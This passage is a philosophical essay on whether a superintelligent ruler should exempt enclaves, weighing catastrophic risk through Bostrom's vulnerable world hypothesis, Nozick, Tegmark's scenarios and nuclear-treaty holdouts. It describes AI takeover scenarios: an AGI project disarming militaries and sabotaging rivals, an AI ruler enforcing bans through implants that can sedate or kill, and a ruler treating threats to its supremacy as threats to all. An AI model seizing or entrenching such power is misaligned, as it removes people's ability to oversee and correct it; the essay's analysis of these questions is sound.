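The strongest practical objection to letting anyone live in an enclave, meaning a territory whose inhabitants are exempt from most or all of the ruler's authority, is that someone there could kill people on the other side of the world. An adult in Arden who turns down a cure usually risks only his own life, but one who builds a weapon, releases a dangerous germ or creates a rival superintelligence could endanger everyone, without most of the other inhabitants knowing. The objection has force even if refusers are right about consent. Nozick himself lets people forbid others' very risky acts if they follow his principle of compensation.

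### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

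Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Any inventive science student could eventually have worked out the method. No government could have kept it secret for long or collected all the glass, and in any large population a few people would have used the method out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity.

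Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious shared problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

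The most important case for enclaves is a hypothetical germ that five moderately skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions if released in a single place. Bostrom thinks that if this were possible, somebody in today's world would probably do it within a few years. Halving the number of people who wanted to do it would reduce this kind of risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, since one team might be enough.

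Bostrom therefore considers watching everybody. In his example, people wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious activity, and human officers can question the wearer or send the police. If this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output. It would have to cover everyone, because a germ made in one unwatched country could kill people in all the others. By the same reasoning, exempting even a single valley could be too dangerous. Bostrom compares a country that refused such safeguards out of respect for privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the country was otherwise well governed.

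But the argument supports much less than final authority. Bostrom says it favours only the power to suppress acts that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns, and to solve international problems where failure would be devastating. A ruler could have that power without deciding what the valley's school teaches or how its courts divide a farm.

### Doubts about the hypothesis

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says that it supports surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true. The economist Robin Hanson would presumably put that probability lower. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to easy mass destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

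Bostrom lists several dangers of the remedy without trying to weigh them. Surveillance could help despots or let an intolerant majority impose its way of life on everybody. A world government could also become a single point of failure, because it might never allow experiments that would reveal a better system. Even a benevolent ruler might be wrong about how people should live, and enclaves are experiments that could reveal the mistake.

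The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating invention as a matter of luck. New technologies depend on older ones, so *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping them in advance. People could then avoid the most dangerous lines of research instead of watching everyone for signs of trouble. Ćirković offers this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals and accepts that a full map is far off. A superintelligent ruler could probably draw a much better one, but it would have to stay secret because a murderer could use it to find dangerous technologies.

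Ćirković also suggests that repression creates some of the people Bostrom fears. His example is Ye Wenjie, in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is poor evidence about how often this happens, but the possibility matters when a majority forces people to live under a ruler they reject. If monitoring halved the chance that each attack succeeded but tripled the number of people who attempted one, the total risk would rise by half.

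### How small risks add up

A majority could reasonably tolerate one enclave that was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still fear a thousand of them. If each of *n* enclaves has a yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*). If 1,000 enclaves each have a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 years is about 63%.

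| Yearly chance per enclave | Chance of a catastrophe in 100 years, 10 enclaves | Chance of a catastrophe in 100 years, 1,000 enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that an accident in one enclave doesn't change the chance of an accident in another. But real enclaves might copy one another's laboratory methods and so share mistakes. In the extreme case, where either all of them or none caused a catastrophe in a given year, the 63% would fall to 0.1%, though a year with catastrophes would be far worse.

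The formula also assumes a constant risk, which is hard to believe if technology improves. If each enclave began with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million and that chance doubled every decade, the total risk over the century would be about 10% instead of 0.1%.

The result also depends heavily on estimates that nobody could check against experience. Suppose the ruler is 90% sure that each enclave's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100 million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really 1 in 100,000. The overall risk from a thousand enclaves over a century is then about 6%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower estimate is wrong. An advocate of the ruler can fairly argue that a good safety record doesn't settle the matter, because a thousand enclaves with the higher risk would still have a 90% chance of getting through their first ten years without a catastrophe.

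### Choosing which enclaves must stop

If each enclave had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe during the century, ten enclaves would create a 1% risk and a thousand would create a 63% risk. People might accept the first risk but not the second, though each of the thousand could still truthfully say that its own risk was only 0.1%. Nozick raises this puzzle about independents who punish people on their own judgment. One of them may endanger others very little, while a large number make life dangerous for everybody. He thinks other people may then band together and forbid the dangerous total, but he denies that anyone has the right to pick who may continue.

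Closing the newest enclaves because they brought the total over the limit seems unfair, since the newest is no more dangerous than the oldest and the total would have been just as high if they had arrived in the opposite order. Nozick suggests that the independents could agree to share out a limited number of permits, perhaps by lot, and perhaps let the winners sell them. But each independent would do better by staying out of the agreement and carrying on while the others cut back.

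A superintelligent ruler could run the lottery perfectly and enforce the result, but its intelligence would not give it the right to do so. It could avoid choosing among enclaves by setting the same risk limit for all of them. If each of the thousand cut its yearly risk to 1 in 10 million, for example by giving up one kind of laboratory, the total risk would fall to 1% and all could stay open. This would still forbid work that is nearly harmless in any one place, which Nozick finds troubling, but it would take much less from refusers than closing 990 enclaves.

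The ruler's own subjects also add to the total risk. If their laboratories create a 2% risk over the century and the enclaves create 1%, it isn't obvious that the enclaves should be the only ones to reduce their risk. The majority may prefer to keep its laboratories because they produce cures, but the refusers did not ask for those cures.

### Guarding an enclave from outside

A ruler powerful enough to be feared may also be able to contain enclaves easily. If it could enforce its laws on every unwilling household on Earth, it could probably also guard the borders of a thousand enclaves. Suppose guarding them reduced each enclave's yearly risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million. Their combined risk over a century would fall from 63% to 0.1%. Even perfect control of life inside the enclaves could then reduce it by only another 0.1 percentage points, which would be a weak reason to rule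 people who refused.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, suggests that if AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build it could become a world government in practice. The project might raise an army very rapidly, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop rivals from building superintelligence. A ruler with those powers would have little to fear from an army raised in the valley.

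Weapons that need no army are harder to contain. Bostrom's account of surveillance suggests asking how long a dangerous project would take, how visible it would be, and whether it would look different from harmless work. A missile factory would be easy to detect on all three counts. A rival superintelligence would also be easy to detect if it needed large numbers of advanced chips and a power station, and the ruler could refuse to sell the chips. But if someone could build one on ordinary computers, the project might look like any other office. Someone might also be able to grow a dangerous germ in the back room of a clinic that grows bacteria to make antibiotics.

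The ruler could protect its own subjects against germs with vaccines, air filters and early warnings, and offer the same protection to the enclaves. How well this works depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. Bostrom warns that for some technologies the attacker may have the advantage permanently. If that is true of germs, these defences aren't enough, and somebody has to inspect clinics inside the enclaves.

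### Three policies and what they cost

The ruler could allow no exemptions, exempt enclaves that accept inspection, or ban a few technologies and enforce the bans from outside.

| Policy | What refusers lose | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Their own courts, laws and schools, and any place outside the ruler's authority | The ruler makes a mistake that nobody is free to avoid, or creates enemies by using force |
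| Exemption with inspection | Privacy in the places that inspectors visit, and the power to keep them out | Inspectors miss a project or begin to supervise unrelated matters |
| Exemption with a few banned technologies, guarded from outside | Those technologies, and trade in supplies that could help to make them | Someone builds a weapon from materials already inside |

Guarding an enclave from outside suits a farming community that has no laboratory and doesn't want one. The refusers who reject the most technology are the easiest to leave alone. Isolated peoples in the Amazon pose no danger that could justify an inspection, and a valley like an Amish settlement would pose very little. Arden is different if it has universities, drug companies and computer centres, because a ban on dangerous biology could block medical research it needs.

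Inspection would let Arden keep that research. Inspectors from other enclaves could visit the few buildings with the relevant equipment and stay out of homes, schools and courts. Sealed instruments that report only whether a forbidden germ is present could do the job instead. Inspection would still be a loss to someone who refused the ruler because she didn't want it watching her. The independent would lose more than the valley would, because her laboratory, if she has one, is probably in her house.

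Abolishing all exemptions would be justified as a safety measure only if direct rule would remove a serious danger that neither guarding nor inspection could. In Bostrom's worst cases, where anyone could make a weapon at home from ordinary materials, that might be true. Even then, safety would require watching what people make more than governing how they live. A refuser might accept such surveillance to avoid being killed, just as Bostrom thinks someone who values national sovereignty might reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

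### Countries outside the nuclear treaty

Governments have lived with holdouts from a security regime since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-armed countries and requires its other members to do without nuclear weapons and accept inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they didn't violate it by building nuclear weapons, though Israel has never officially admitted having any. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

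Supporters of universal rule could reasonably be alarmed that three of the main holdouts from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty built the weapon its members had agreed not to spread. But refusing to join doesn't always mean wanting a bomb. South Sudan has stayed out since becoming independent in 2011 and has never tried to build one. Joining doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, since Iraq was a member when it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

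Other governments mostly tried to contain the holdouts instead of ruling them. They restricted sales of nuclear technology, especially after India's first test in 1974. In 2008 the main suppliers made an exception for India, which had agreed to open many of its civilian reactors to international inspectors but kept its military sites closed. An enclave could make a similar bargain by opening its biology laboratory in return for supplies. But closed military sites would not be acceptable if a single weapon could kill billions.

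No holdout has used a nuclear weapon in war, but this record is too short to prove the arrangement is safe. Israel, India and Pakistan have had nuclear explosives for roughly 140 years in total, counting from about 1967, 1974 and 1998 respectively. Even if each country had a 1 in 200 chance of using one in any given year, the chance of no use over that time would be about even. Governments also tolerated these countries partly because forcing them to disarm could have meant war. A superintelligent ruler could disarm an enclave easily, so it would need a better reason than fear of war to leave one alone.

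### Self-rule under a thin common authority

Several writers have imagined worlds in which communities govern themselves under a common authority with very few powers. Nozick argues at the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people are too different for any one society to be best for all of them, and asks readers to imagine one that would suit Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, among many others. He proposes a framework in which groups try out their own ideas and people join or leave as they wish. A community may be strict or even communist, as long as its members are there voluntarily. The central authority would mainly stop communities from invading one another, settle disputes they could not resolve peacefully, and protect each person's right to leave.

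Nozick's argument relies partly on human ignorance, since he knows of nobody who could design a good society for beings as complicated as people. A superintelligent ruler might be able to. But Nozick also thinks that people have to try ideas out in practice, not just simulate them on a computer, and that they would still want different things. He calls utopians who would force everyone into one pattern "imperialistic". That would describe a majority that imposed its ruler on the valley, but not the people in the valley, who only want their own way of life to exist somewhere.

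The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar world in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a group of empty islands, and anyone with enough like-minded friends may settle one under its own charter. A common government called UniGov keeps an army to stop islands from attacking one another. It also stops pollution that harms other islands, blocks media that an island doesn't want, collects taxes, and helps anyone who wants to leave their island.

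UniGov's power over pollution would presumably cover an escaped germ, but acting after the escape would be too late. Bostrom notes that dangerous emissions build up slowly, so officials can punish polluters afterwards, while they would have to stop an act of mass destruction before it happened. UniGov would therefore need to inspect or guard the islands, and Alexander doesn't give it that power. Alexander also doubts that the scheme is practical, because the world has no vast unsettled frontier and people rarely move for political reasons even when they can. A superintelligent ruler could perhaps build new islands, but most refusers would still have friends, jobs and family where they already lived.

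In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a scenario he calls the benevolent dictator, in which a superintelligent AI rules the world. The AI divides the Earth into sectors for people with different tastes, such as art, religion, wildlife or traditional farming. Each sector can have its own rules, but the AI forbids people everywhere to harm one another, make weapons or try to create a rival superintelligence.

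Those universal bans closely resemble a short list of forbidden technologies, but Tegmark's AI enforces them from inside the enclaves. Everyone has a bracelet or an implant through which the AI can watch, punish, sedate or kill them. The AI also punishes people for breaking local rules, because a person who punished another would violate the ban on harm. People in the valley could farm as they liked in the traditional sector but could not run a court that could punish anyone. The AI also limits how many children people may have. Some inhabitants want more say over their society but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. So a short list of bans protects refusers only if it also limits how the ruler enforces them.

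Another of Tegmark's scenarios, the Gatekeeper, comes closer to that. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it as an AI that interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. The valley could keep its courts under such an AI. But the majority would lose a lot, because the scenario also permanently halts technological progress, and the people who voted for a ruler wanted its cures.

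### Who decides that an enclave is dangerous?

If the ruler decides which enclaves are dangerous, it is judging a dispute in which it has a stake. A benevolent ruler wouldn't lie about the risk, but it might sincerely count any threat to its own supremacy as a threat to everyone. A machine that only helped an enclave keep secrets could then look to the ruler like a weapon.

Even a very accurate ruler would raise many false alarms, because real plots would be rare. Suppose that about once a century, one of the 1,000 enclaves starts a project that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that the ruler's yearly check detects such a project 99% of the time but wrongly accuses 1% of harmless enclaves. The check would then raise about 1,000 false alarms a century for every real one. A second, closer look would be a sensible response to an alarm, but closing every accused enclave would ruin about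 1,000 innocent communities to stop one guilty one.

Bostrom expects that after bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He may be right, but public support would not make the policy fair to people in enclaves, who would be the easiest to suspect. A ruler that could contain a suspicious laboratory for a week while it checked again would also have much less excuse for the policy than a frightened human government.

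The ruler may be unable to explain why it is alarmed without increasing the danger. In Bostrom's story of easy atomic bombs, the physicist Leo Szilard can't persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. Likewise, the ruler might order the valley to hand over a common chemical and refuse to say why. It could give its reason to three people chosen by the valley and sworn to secrecy. The other inhabitants would still have to take the order on trust, but they would be trusting their own neighbours.

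A panel of people from enclaves and from the ruled world could decide whether the evidence justified anything beyond a brief emergency closure. The panel would have to follow criteria that everyone knew before an enclave was founded. This would work for a hidden stock of germs, which human experts can recognize, but badly for a danger that only a superintelligence could understand. If the ruler held final authority, it could also overrule the panel.

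How the ruler treats enclaves also affects how dangerous they become. Forethought argues that countries outside the first AGI project would be more likely to steal the AI, neglect safety or launch an attack if they expected a world government to take over. It therefore recommends giving them major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty later. Likewise, Arden has more reason to build a secret weapon if it expects the ruler to abolish it. But Forethought's note doesn't explain how a project that could disarm everyone else can make such assurances credible.

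### Harm from the ruled world

Enclaves also have reason to fear the people outside. Bostrom notes that European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for many of the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had invented neither. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with 15 megatons of force instead of the expected 6, because scientists had misjudged the behavior of one form of lithium. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A competent ruler would make fewer such mistakes, but it might attempt much larger experiments.

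If the ruler's experiments had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone in the valley, the inhabitants' risk over a century would be about 1%. The yearly risk is a thousand times the 1 in 10 million that a uniform limit might allow them to impose on others. The inhabitants could fairly demand that the ruler meet the same standard. They could also ask for their own inspectors, though the inspectors might not understand what they saw.

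The ruled world could also break up an enclave without hurting anybody. Tegmark describes a different scenario, with many superintelligent AIs, in which the inhabitants of human-only zones have banned the sale of land to machines. The AIs could still encourage political campaigns to lift the ban, and even people who distrusted technology might sell some land to save a sick child. A kind ruler could treat the child without asking for land, but its wealth would tempt people to leave, and it might be able to persuade almost anyone.

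Alexander's UniGov would let the valley decide how much outside media it received. That would protect the valley from constant persuasion but could also let the council hide the outside world from people who wanted to know about it. A better rule would forbid the ruler to campaign or buy land in the valley, and leave each adult free to ask the ruler questions. The valley might still shrink as people left for a richer life, but they would have chosen to go.
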